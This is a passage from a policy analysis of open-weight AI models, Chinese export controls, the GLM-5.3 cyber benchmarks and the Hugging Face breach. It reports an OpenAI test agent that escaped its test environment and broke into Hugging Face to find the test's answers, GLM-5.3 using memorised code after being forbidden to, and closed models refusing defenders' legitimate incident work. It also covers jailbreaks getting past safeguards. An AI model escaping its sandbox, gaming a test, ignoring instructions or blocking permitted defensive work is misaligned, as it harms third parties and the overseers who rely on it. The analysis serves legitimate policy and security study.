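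Leaders of Chinese AI companies told Asia Society around the time of the conference that the government hadn't pressed them to close their models. That is compatible with the Reuters report, since officials can discuss a restriction without yet asking companies to follow it. Beijing also has reasons to hesitate. Semafor notes that limits could undermine Beijing's pitch to lower-income countries that Chinese open models, unlike expensive American ones, are a tool for development.

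The ministry published its draft on 16 October. It would add 23 AI technologies to the list of those that China bans or restricts from export, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies have had to register certain transfers since that day, and the public could comment until 15 November. Large models would come under the controls if they meet any one of three conditions, which Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, takes from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster:

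- the developer used more than 10^26 calculations to train the model
- the model has more than 2 trillion parameters
- it is among the ten most capable in the world

GLM-5.2 has well under 2 trillion parameters, but Artificial Analysis ranked it third among all available models when it came out, so a similar release today could meet the third condition. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters.

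The draft is milder than the July talks suggested. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which Brand and Lambert describe as automatic approval, and anything already public would fall outside the rules. According to the same state-linked account, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed the registration by 22 October and gained the right to publish models and license them abroad. But officials would also ban exports of models trained on what they classify as "core data". EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that they would restrict exports of AI vulnerability-discovery tools, which defenders abroad might want.

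### What limits would do to Tang's claim

Limits on future models wouldn't affect GLM-5.2. Thousands of copies could be on servers in dozens of countries, and neither Beijing nor Zhipu could delete them. The ministry acknowledges this by exempting public technology.

But people who want irrevocable access usually want it to up-to-date models. A bank that relies on GLM-5.2 to check its software for vulnerabilities in 2026 will want a better model in 2027, because attackers will have one. Beijing could stop the release of new models. Nobody could revoke the copy the bank had already downloaded, but that copy would become a little less useful every month.

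The October draft makes this worse in one respect. Companies could offer foreigners a restricted model through an API, a website or an app without a licence, but would need one to transfer the weights. Beijing would therefore place stricter controls on the kind of access Tang says people need than on the kind a company or government can cut off. This makes sense if the aim is to keep control, but it contradicts radical openness.

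Chinese open models give users outside both countries an alternative if Washington restricts American models, but Beijing could block new Chinese releases too, possibly at the same time. Webster thinks Chinese officials may be comfortable with open releases now partly because Chinese models are roughly six months behind American ones. Any new danger will therefore probably appear in the United States first, leaving Beijing time to block the next release. If officials do see it this way, they would be most likely to stop publication just after Washington had restricted its own models for the same reason, which is when people elsewhere would most want an alternative. Those people would be less vulnerable if developers in several other countries also published frontier models, and Tang's argument is a good reason for those countries to want such models.

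## The Hugging Face breach: defenders using GLM-5.2

Hugging Face, an American company, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in less than a month after Zhipu published the model's weights. The company runs a very large public site where developers share AI models and datasets. According to its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, an autonomous AI agent had got into part of its systems and taken credentials, such as the keys that let one program log in to another.

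At that point Hugging Face didn't know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent was its own. OpenAI had been testing how well a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, could exploit software vulnerabilities. It had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test. The agent left its test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later technical report, which covers about 17,600 of the agent's actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agent opened was five datasets that seem connected to the test.

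### What the model did and what people did

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to pick real threats out of routine alerts, flagged the attack. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) credits GLM-5.2 with helping to detect the breach as well as respond to it. But Hugging Face doesn't name the model in its monitoring system, and describes using GLM-5.2 only for the analysis afterwards.

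Several security tools picked up signs of the agent, but the monitoring did not combine these signs or raise their priority as it should have, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The agent was busiest on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day.

The security team cut off the agent's network access on 13 July. While stopping it, they recovered some of the agent's logs of what it had tried. They needed to know what it had read and which credentials it had taken, but there were far too many records to go through by hand.

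They first sent the records to closed models. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The records were full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the models refused much of the work. The team then turned to GLM-5.2, and the analysis went roughly like this:

1. The team ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines.
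2. AI agents built on the model read the whole log and put together a timeline of the attack.
3. With the model's help, the team decoded most of the data that the agent had disguised.
4. The agents listed the credentials that the intruder had touched, and the traces that would help the team recognise it elsewhere.
5. They separated real damage from decoy activity.

Hugging Face says this took hours, where such work usually takes days. noze reports that decoding the traffic revealed four times as many exposed secrets as a simple search of the logs. If the team had missed the rest, an intruder might have been able to use them to get back in, though Hugging Face reduced this risk by also starting to replace other secrets as a precaution.

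Hugging Face's staff made the repairs themselves. They closed the vulnerability that had let the agent in, revoked the stolen credentials, tightened the controls on their servers and reported the attack to law enforcement. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials when OpenAI got in touch to ask for this.

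They also rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies, according to an article for SANS, a security training institute, by a co-author of a post-mortem on the breach. The agent had left behind bits of test code that the team couldn't tell from real hacking tools. GLM-5.2 was good at explaining what had happened, but apparently this didn't give the team enough confidence to leave the affected machines running. The post-mortem, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), names three things that worked in the response: replacing credentials on a large scale, replacing machines instead of repairing them, and using AI to reconstruct the timeline, which was the only one of the three where GLM-5.2 was central.

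### The argument from refusals

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thinks closed models are dangerous to rely on in an emergency because they may refuse to look at malicious code or may flag the defender's account. He told Fortune that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*).

The refusals are easy to understand because a victim and a criminal can send identical requests. A victim might paste in a piece of malicious code and ask what it does, and so might a criminal who had bought the code and wanted to adapt it. Without information about who is asking, a safeguard has to allow both requests or refuse both.

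The case shows that safeguards hinder defenders when they can't distinguish defence from attack. Hugging Face lost time during an emergency, and would have lost much more without another model to use. Running a model on its own machines avoided this problem and also kept the attack data and credentials in-house. Cohere's experience with a Qwen model suggests that the data stays in-house only if the machines can't send it out, which a security team can arrange.

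Open weights therefore gave Hugging Face something that the closed models it tried did not, as the marginal-risk test requires. The case is also good evidence for one premise of the shared flaw-finding claim, that published weights let defenders use a capable model on private material. It provides little evidence about whether defenders gain more than attackers.

Refusals also happened outside live attacks. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, the leader of another team writes that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused its security requests, and that Fable flagged a request for a security scan, which is closer to everyday work than Hugging Face's emergency was.

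David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, concluded from the breach that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue. But one reason to limit them is that attackers would otherwise get the same help from the most capable models available. Hugging Face didn't go as far as Sacks, and wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

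The lack of refusals that made GLM-5.2 useful to Hugging Face would also make it useful to criminals. SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, tested it on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks that could be misused, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

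### Would approved access have worked as well?

The alternative to a model that helps everybody is a closed model that helps people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Anthropic already offered this through its Cyber Verification Program, which lifted some of the blocks on work that can serve both attack and defence. According to *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, as the page stood in mid-July, security professionals could apply for free, and Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two business days.

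So Hugging Face could probably have applied, provided it didn't use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, where the programme wasn't available. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't mention an application. OpenAI had a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, but brought Hugging Face into it only after the breach.

Applying during the attack would have been too late to help stop it. If Hugging Face had applied on Saturday 11 July, Anthropic could have met its response target by answering on Tuesday, a day after the team cut off the agent. Approval on Tuesday could still have helped with the later analysis. Some applicants hear back within a business day, according to *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a blog post by the technology company WWT, but even that is slow when an intruder is making thousands of attempts a day.

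If Hugging Face had joined beforehand, it would probably have met far fewer refusals, but still some. WWT writes that both programmes permit malware analysis but block work on command and control, the channels an attacker uses to direct a break-in. Hugging Face's records contained such material. It isn't clear whether the block would have applied to analysing such a channel rather than building one, but Anthropic warned that approved users might still find legitimate work blocked. Its programme also covered only Opus and Sonnet, so Fable would have kept refusing.

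Approved access would have been worse for privacy. Anthropic required members to let it retain their data, so records of the attack, including any credentials in them, would have been stored on another company's servers. Revoking the credentials first would have removed much of the danger, but the team needed the analysis partly to learn which ones to revoke.

Anthropic has since made its programme more useful to a company in Hugging Face's position. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes a new tier, introduced on 6 October 2026, that explicitly covers incident response and malware analysis and is open to individuals as well as organisations. The tier still generally requires data retention, though some customers are exempt, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. If the tier works well, the argument from refusals will be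 weaker than it was in July, and the case for open weights will rest more on keeping data in-house.

Delangue wants powerful models for all defenders, "not just a few selected ones", as TechRadar quotes him, so a better application process would not satisfy him. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access at its own discretion, and in June a government order cut off everyone's access to Fable. A defender who has downloaded a model would keep full access to it in either case.

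But a downloaded model needs preparation too. Hugging Face advises other companies to have one vetted and ready before an attack, and the SANS article says: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." This slightly understates the value of approved access, since a company can also get approval and test the closed model in advance. A careful company would prepare both, using the approved closed model if it is more capable and keeping an open one for requests the closed model refuses and data that shouldn't be sent to it.

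Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to run its own model, because it is an AI company with suitable machines and people who know how to use them. Few hospitals could set up a model as large as GLM-5.2 during an attack. A hospital could pay a hosting company to run the model, but it would then have to send its data to that company, which might apply its own filters.

### One attack or millions

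Hugging Face's experience is a single case, and the company has a stake in the debate over open models. Its business is built around them, and Delangue had opposed restrictions on them before the breach. OpenAI confirms part of its account, that Hugging Face was already investigating with open models when the two companies made contact. But companies that got what they needed from a closed model had little reason to write about it, so we can't tell from this case how often refusals hinder defenders.

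The case is also weaker evidence for Chinese models than for open models in general. Sherman argues that if the United States had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had only the American models that failed it. But those models were closed. Hugging Face wrote that it had used open-weight models, "in particular" GLM-5.2, and didn't say whether an American open model could have done the same work. Sherman makes a stronger argument in asking policymakers to test how useful each model is to defenders instead of judging it by its country of origin.

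The attack came from models that OpenAI, a closed developer, was testing, and it didn't depend on open weights. This supports the point in Microsoft's letter that closed models can fail too. Afterwards, though, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype, which a developer can't do to published weights.

Delangue has since claimed more broadly that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated. He said the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" because attackers move faster than defenders, and a hospital can't change its tactics within a week as a ransomware gang can. The Next Web, relaying TechCrunch, reports both remarks and adds that Zhipu published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

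Delangue is right that defences are easy to copy. Once one company works out how to read an attacker's logs with an open model, it can publish the method, and thousands of others can use it, paying only for the computing. Zhipu made a similar appeal in August when it promoted GLM-5.3 as an "open shield", and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* cited the breach as a sign that Zhipu's models help defenders.

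Even so, the breach is a poor example of a system stopping an attack, because defenders used GLM-5.2 to analyze an intrusion that had already succeeded. The slow parts of the response were the ones Papadatos has in mind. Hugging Face could rebuild a third of its infrastructure because it had clean copies and engineers available. A hospital doing the same might have to postpone operations, and some of its equipment may run on old software that is hard to replace. If a better model cuts the log analysis from three days to three hours, the hospital still has weeks of repairs to do, while a gang with the same model can start on its next target immediately.

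Papadatos's argument also has a gap, because keeping GLM-5.2's weights private would have slowed the gang only if they had no comparable model, and it could also have slowed a defender in Hugging Face's position. His rule is also hard to apply to this kind of work, because a model has to understand attacks quite well to explain one. Alibaba's selective training data for Qwen4-Max might separate the two abilities, but a defender can't download that model to test it on a log full of malicious code.

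## GLM-5.3: finding software vulnerabilities and delaying the weights

On 14 August 2026, about a month after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 and offered much more evidence on whether open models help defenders more than attackers. The company said the model was almost as good as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at identifying software vulnerabilities, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters. It also published a count of vulnerabilities already found, and promised to release the weights in about two weeks, after assessing the model's security and strengthening its safeguards.

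IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that Zhipu released the weights on the evening of 28 August, though some accounts give 25 August. So Zhipu used the shared claim about finding flaws to argue for openness, but considered openness risky enough to delay.

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu attributes every gain to post-training, the later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Axios reports that Zhipu deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model's skill at building exploits then grew well beyond what its designers had aimed for. The model card is therefore only partly right to call the cyber skills "emergent" and to say that they developed faster than Zhipu expected.

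### What the three benchmarks measure

Zhipu reported three cyber benchmarks. None of them requires a model to find a previously unknown flaw, though news reports often describe them as tests of finding flaws.

CyberGym, from the University of California, Berkeley, has 1,507 tasks drawn from 188 software projects. Each task concerns a bug that has already been fixed. noze's *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* (2026) explains that the model has to write an input that triggers the bug and crashes the program in a way a checking tool can detect. A model's score depends heavily on how much it is told about the bug. In the benchmark's original paper, one older model succeeded 3.45% of the time with the least information and 17.12% with the most. Zhipu doesn't state in its model card how much information it gave its model.

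ExploitBench covers the next stage of an attack. According to UK AISI and CAISI, it measures whether a model can develop a complete exploit when given a vulnerability. It uses 41 known bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model can show up to 16 capabilities on each bug, from causing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, which means it showed an average of 8.7 of the 16 capabilities per bug.

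ExploitGym has 869 attack-development tasks in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, and counts how many the model completes within a time limit.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (%) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench (%) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours (tasks) | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours (tasks) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

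GLM-5.3 leads on CyberGym by about ten of 1,507 tasks, and Zhipu ran the test once, so the three models are effectively tied. On the two exploit tests, GLM-5.3 is far behind both American models.

Zhipu adjusted the "hours" in ExploitGym for each model's usual speed, which was 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. A later article from noze, *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method*, takes this to mean that every model could generate the same number of tokens. But Zhipu's footnote could also mean that each model got two hours at its own usual speed, in which case GLM-5.3 could generate nearly three times as many tokens as Kimi K3. The footnote lists only GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max as models that Zhipu tested itself, so the figures for American models probably come from elsewhere.

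Sources disagree about which Anthropic model the third column describes. Zhipu's model card labels it "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", and Axios and noze follow the card. Baptista and Chen, and DeepLearning.AI, give the same numbers for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, so the two have the same underlying skill. The cyber scores are most likely those of Mythos 5. Hugging Face found in July that Fable refuses a lot of security work, so it could hardly have scored 78% on a test of writing exploits. The label matters because only vetted organisations can use Mythos, and Zhipu gave everyone a model that matched Mythos on CyberGym when it published GLM-5.3's weights.

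The table also helps in judging marginal risk, because anyone could already download GLM-5.2, which scored 77.2% on CyberGym, and Kimi K3, which scored 80.0%. GLM-5.3 is a little better than those models at triggering known bugs and far better at turning them into attacks. Turning bugs into attacks is the skill attackers need most, though it also helps defenders, since a working exploit proves that a bug is serious and helps a busy maintainer decide what to fix first.

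### The argument for an open shield

Zhipu wrote on X that an open world can't have only open attack surfaces and "must also have an open shield". It was repeating the Chinese industry's common argument that open weights help people find flaws. It also complained that closed developers give their strongest cyber models only to organisations they have vetted, which leaves out many open-source developers and small security teams.

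The complaint is reasonable. To help the people left out, Zhipu started Open Source Shield, a programme that audits selected open-source projects, gives people access to the model for defensive work and adds code-auditing functions to ZCode, Zhipu's programming product. Zhipu also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan collections of code, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a Wired article that ChinaTechNews republished.

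However, Zhipu can run all of these services without publishing any weights. Anthropic did something similar with a closed model in Project Glasswing, which gave trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that Zhipu seemed to be proposing a Glasswing "with Chinese characteristics" that treats openness as an asset.

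To justify publishing the weights, Zhipu needs to show what people can do with them that they couldn't do with access to a service. A bank can use them to search its private code without sending it to anyone. The maintainer of an open-source project gains less, because the code is already public. Maintainers are more likely to be short of time and hardware, and Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum*, calls the hardware barrier brutal. Most maintainers would find a free scan more useful than weights they can't run. The published weights do protect them if Zhipu ends the free scans, because another company could offer the same model.

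### The disclosure ledger

Zhipu lists its findings in a public register, the Security Disclosure Ledger. When noze read it on 18 August, it contained 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Zhipu had disclosed 53 of them, and the other 2,383 were under embargo, meaning the finders were keeping the details private, normally to give maintainers time to prepare a fix. Some were in the Linux kernel and in widely used Apache projects, and some dated back about 40 years, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

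This is better evidence of skill at finding flaws than the CyberGym score, because nobody had given the model these bugs. But the model didn't find them alone. Clouditera Security submitted 1,364 of the findings (56%), a Tsinghua University laboratory 325, a Nankai University laboratory 212, and the security company nsfocus 205. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names several more Chinese security firms that worked on the tests, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. noze concludes that the figures reflect the work of a disclosure programme rather than that of a model.

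The specialists matter because many of the candidates a model produces turn out to be worthless. In the CyberGym paper's search for new bugs, AI agents caused 759 crashes in supposedly repaired software, and people checking them by hand confirmed nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, about one for every 84 crashes. GLM-5.3 may well do better than those older agents, but somebody who downloads it doesn't get Clouditera's staff to sort the results. A small criminal group would have the same problem, though it can stop at the first usable flaw.

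noze counts 1,097 of the findings as critical or high in severity, and Axios also writes that more than 1,000 were. SC Media and *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* call them medium-to-high instead. noze's version is more reliable because it comes from the register itself. The grades may still be too generous, depending on whether the model, the partners or the maintainers assigned them. Anthropic keeps a similar ledger, and VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, notes that Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude overestimated the severity of its own findings. If GLM-5.3 did Zhipu's grading, it may have made the same mistake.

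The most important number for the shared flaw-finding claim is how many of the vulnerabilities have been repaired, but the counts that noze took from Zhipu's register don't include it. By 2 November, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities of its own finding in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, about 12% (Anthropic's disclosure dashboard). The true share is probably higher, because some projects fix flaws without telling anyone and some of the reports were recent. But this was about six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and its staff and partners had reviewed the findings before sending them. There's little reason to expect maintainers to have patched Zhipu's findings faster.

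All the findings in the launch ledger also date from before Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights. They show that defenders with access to good models can find a great many flaws, and Zhipu deserves credit for that. They can't show that publishing the weights helped. (Zhipu credits its "GLM models" in general, so defenders may have found some of the flaws with GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public.)

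### The 76-day gap

If 2,383 vulnerabilities are secret and unrepaired, publishing a model that can find them could let attackers discover them before maintainers repair them. Suppose a security firm tells a project's maintainers about a flaw on 14 August and gives them 90 days, until 12 November, to repair it before the firm publishes the details. Anyone can download the model that found the flaw from 28 August, 14 days after the launch. For the remaining 76 days, an attacker could use the model to find the same flaw, which the maintainers might not have repaired yet.

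The gap is the day users have the repair minus the day the weights are released, both counted from the launch. The table shows the gap under different circumstances.

| Circumstances | Calculation | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|
| The firm reports at launch and maintainers use all 90 days | 90 − 14 | 76 |
| The firm reports 30 days before the launch | 60 − 14 | 46 |
| Maintainers repair the flaw in 10 days and users update at once | 10 − 14 | None |
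| Maintainers use all 90 days and users take 30 more to update | 120 − 14 | 106 |
| Zhipu holds the weights back for 90 days | 90 − 90 | None |

The 90 days are an assumption, and the time allowed before disclosure varies between projects. In *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to an open-source security mailing list, Dahlman (2026) contrasts 90 days for a report to the software's own developers with the 14-day maximum embargo on flaws reported to such lists. If all the embargoes had lasted 14 days, they would have ended on the day the weights came out. That wouldn't have helped much unless the repairs were also ready, because once the embargoes ended, attackers could have read about the flaws without needing a model.

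The example also assumes that an attacker with GLM-5.3 would find the same flaw. Often he wouldn't, because he would have to choose the same project and be about as good as the partners at sorting good candidates from bad. But if attackers rediscovered only 5% of the embargoed flaws in time, they would still have about 119 vulnerabilities, and a serious attack may need only one. The 5% is illustrative, and the real rate could be much lower or higher.

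The example overstates the effect of Zhipu's release in one important respect. If an attacker could have found the flaw with GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, it was already exposed before 28 August, and GLM-5.3 only made it somewhat easier to find and much easier to exploit. The weights also let other defenders look for the same flaws during the gap, but when a defender finds a flaw that somebody has already reported, the maintainers mostly get a duplicate report to read.

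Two weeks is much shorter than any of these periods. A 90-day delay would have covered the standard deadline, but not the time users take to install updates. It would also have moved the release of the weights to mid-November, when Zhipu was already offering subscribers GLM-5.4, so the commercial cost of waiting might have been considerable.

### What the two-week delay changed

Wagner said that, to the best of his knowledge, Zhipu was the first Chinese lab to publicly cite safety to justify delaying an open release. He took it as a sign that open-weight risk management in China is becoming more sophisticated.

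A delay can make a release safer if the developer learns something that could change its decision to release the weights, if it improves safeguards that will last, or if defenders use the time to fix vulnerabilities before attackers can use the model.

IT之家 reports that Zhipu added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's cyber abilities, and that vetted security partners took part. The model card gives results on 16 capability benchmarks, with unusually detailed notes on how Zhipu ran them, but none from the safety evaluation. It also omits how often the model refused harmful requests, what Zhipu changed in those two weeks, and what result would have led it to keep the weights private. Zhipu had announced the approximate release date before the evaluation was finished, which suggests that it didn't expect such a result.

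Zhipu said it had built systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the downloadable model, and it seems to be weak. The security research firm Irregular tested the official downloadable version on 13 simulated attacks, and the model refused none of them (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for a competitor, but Irregular's result is consistent with theirs.

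Zhipu also promised to keep the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users under a "trusted access" programme. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* describes these as exploit features restricted to vetted security partners. The programme could work while GLM-5.3 ran only on Zhipu's servers. Since the weights were released on 28 August, it has restricted only people who use Zhipu's own service, and anyone else can run a copy. The company acknowledged in its post on X that it can't control how people use or modify the model once the weights are public. Zhipu might have kept the exploit skills restricted by releasing a version without them, but tests since the release have found nearly the same skills that it reported at launch.

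The licence doesn't replace these controls. It follows the permissive MIT licence almost word for word, with one extra condition. A company that sells access to the model as a service, and whose group earns more than $10 billion in any 12 consecutive months, must pass a security review by Zhipu before using it commercially. noze points out that Zhipu decides the scope and method of that review. The condition could be useful if it led the largest cloud companies to watch for misuse, since they can reach the most customers. But it affects only a handful of firms and wouldn't apply to a ransomware gang.

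Zhipu also published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the plain MIT licence. According to DeepLearning.AI, it did so before the main model's two weeks were up. By 2 September people had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times and GLM-5.3, which Zhipu handled more strictly, about 94,000 times. Zhipu's cyber scores are for the larger model, so Flash may be much less dangerous.

For two weeks, partners could look for vulnerabilities with GLM-5.3 before its weights became public, and this head start was probably the delay's main benefit. Closed developers already provide a much longer one. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on cyber skills and finds that it scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Organisations with access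 to the strongest closed models therefore had about half a year to prepare. Most maintainers and small teams didn't have that access, so for them Zhipu's complaint about closed models is fair.

Wagner is right that the delay was a real change in Chinese practice. A developer that admits a model is dangerous enough to hold back has accepted that openness has downsides, and outsiders can now ask it to explain its next release. But Zhipu's approach in August was more careful than an immediate release mainly in its procedure. A more convincing delay would have lasted until the most serious vulnerabilities its partners found were fixed, instead of a fixed number of days. That rule would be hard to follow because Zhipu doesn't control how fast maintainers work.

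### Brockman's warning and the tests since release

On 17 August, three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to Zhipu's launch page and warned that open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". His warning rests on the argument that attackers who previously lacked such a model would soon have one. OpenAI was an awkward critic, because it competes with Zhipu and its own test models had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier, but that accident doesn't affect the argument.

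DeepLearning.AI replied that the alarm might exceed the threat. It cited the British and American institutes' July test of Kimi K3, in which the model failed to run code of its choosing on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, succeeded on an average of 20. The reply was reasonable in August, when the only tests of GLM-5.3 were Zhipu's own, but it is much less convincing now.

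On 30 October the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute published a test of GLM-5.3 on the same 41 tasks, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 out of 16, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It reached the highest of the benchmark's five tiers on eight tasks, and on seven of those it could run arbitrary code. GLM-5.2 never reached that tier, and Opus 4.8 reached it once. The 41 tasks cost about $679 in estimated usage fees, or less than $17 each.

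Zhipu's own figure of 54.4% is equivalent to 8.70 points, and CAISI measured about 9.8. The results agree fairly well, given that CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task while the Japanese institute generally allowed one. Outside testers have therefore confirmed what Zhipu reported on this point.

In the institute's first run, GLM-5.3 scored only 0.61, well below its predecessor. Staff checked the records and found that the model had submitted nothing to the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings, mostly affecting how the test handled the model's earlier reasoning, and the score rose more than thirteenfold. An evaluator who stopped after the first run could have published a reassuring but completely wrong result. The institute warns that failing to observe an ability under one set of conditions doesn't show that an open-weight model lacks it, since attackers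 can change the set-up as much as they like.

The institute also explains why a high score doesn't mean that GLM-5.3 can break into a real browser. The test runs V8 without the barriers that Chrome puts around it. Because the bugs are public, the model may also have seen fixes or working exploits for them in training.

Irregular's experiments suggest this second worry is serious. Its researchers planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model drew on code it had reconstructed from memory. This sometimes gave it an early clue, presumably because the altered code no longer matched the original, but in other runs it only supported a finding the model had already made. In separate tests, the model repeatedly reproduced memorised code even though the researchers had explicitly forbidden it.

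This weakens the best argument for publishing the weights. A bank that wants to search its private code gains most from having its own copy of GLM-5.3, but that code wasn't in the model's training data, so the model can't compare it with a memorized original. It may therefore find fewer flaws there than its results on public code suggest. Memorization can't explain the previously unknown flaws in Zhipu's ledger in the same way, because there was no correct version to memorize. An independent test on code that has never been public would help measure this effect.

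GLM-5.3 also completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once, moving between machines in the simulated networks and repairing its own tools. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that Irregular called this the strongest result it had recorded for an open-weight model, though GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models. In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because it could build such exploits, and about four months later anyone could download a model that was nearly as good at building them.

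Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, and add that defenders can benefit from the same abilities. The Japanese institute has suggested that when a test shows an open model can now exploit a particular flaw, a company could check whether it runs the affected software and, if so, prioritize the repair. This approach depends on outsiders being able to test the model freely, and the institute hasn't yet tested whether it leads to better decisions.

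Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, gave the strongest reply to Brockman. On 6 October he argued that the case for banning open models was weaker because nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the weeks since its release (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*). The lack of reported attacks is some evidence that the release was less dangerous than some people feared, but less than six weeks had passed, and victims often take longer than that to discover a break-in. Investigators might also never learn which model an attacker had run on their own machines.

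## Government tests and recorded attacks: the evidence on misuse

Lambert's point was only about GLM-5.3, but there is also evidence about open models as a group. The American and British governments tested several Chinese open models in 2026, and security agencies and companies have described real attacks that involved open models or open-source agents.

Government testers don't sell models, so they have less reason than Zhipu or Anthropic to hope for a particular result. But they aren't perfectly neutral, since CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which sent Anthropic the order that cut off Fable in June.

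### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI (2026) published its findings on GLM-5.2 on 17 July, a month after Zhipu released the weights. The testers downloaded the model and ran it on their own servers, as anyone with enough hardware could, instead of going through Zhipu's service. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), they also reproduced Zhipu's scores on two benchmarks to make sure they had set the model up properly. (A faulty set-up made GLM-5.3 look harmless in the Japanese institute's first run.)

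CAISI boils many benchmarks down to one ability score per model. The method, item response theory, comes from human testing, where examiners want to estimate how good the students are and how hard the questions are at the same time. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

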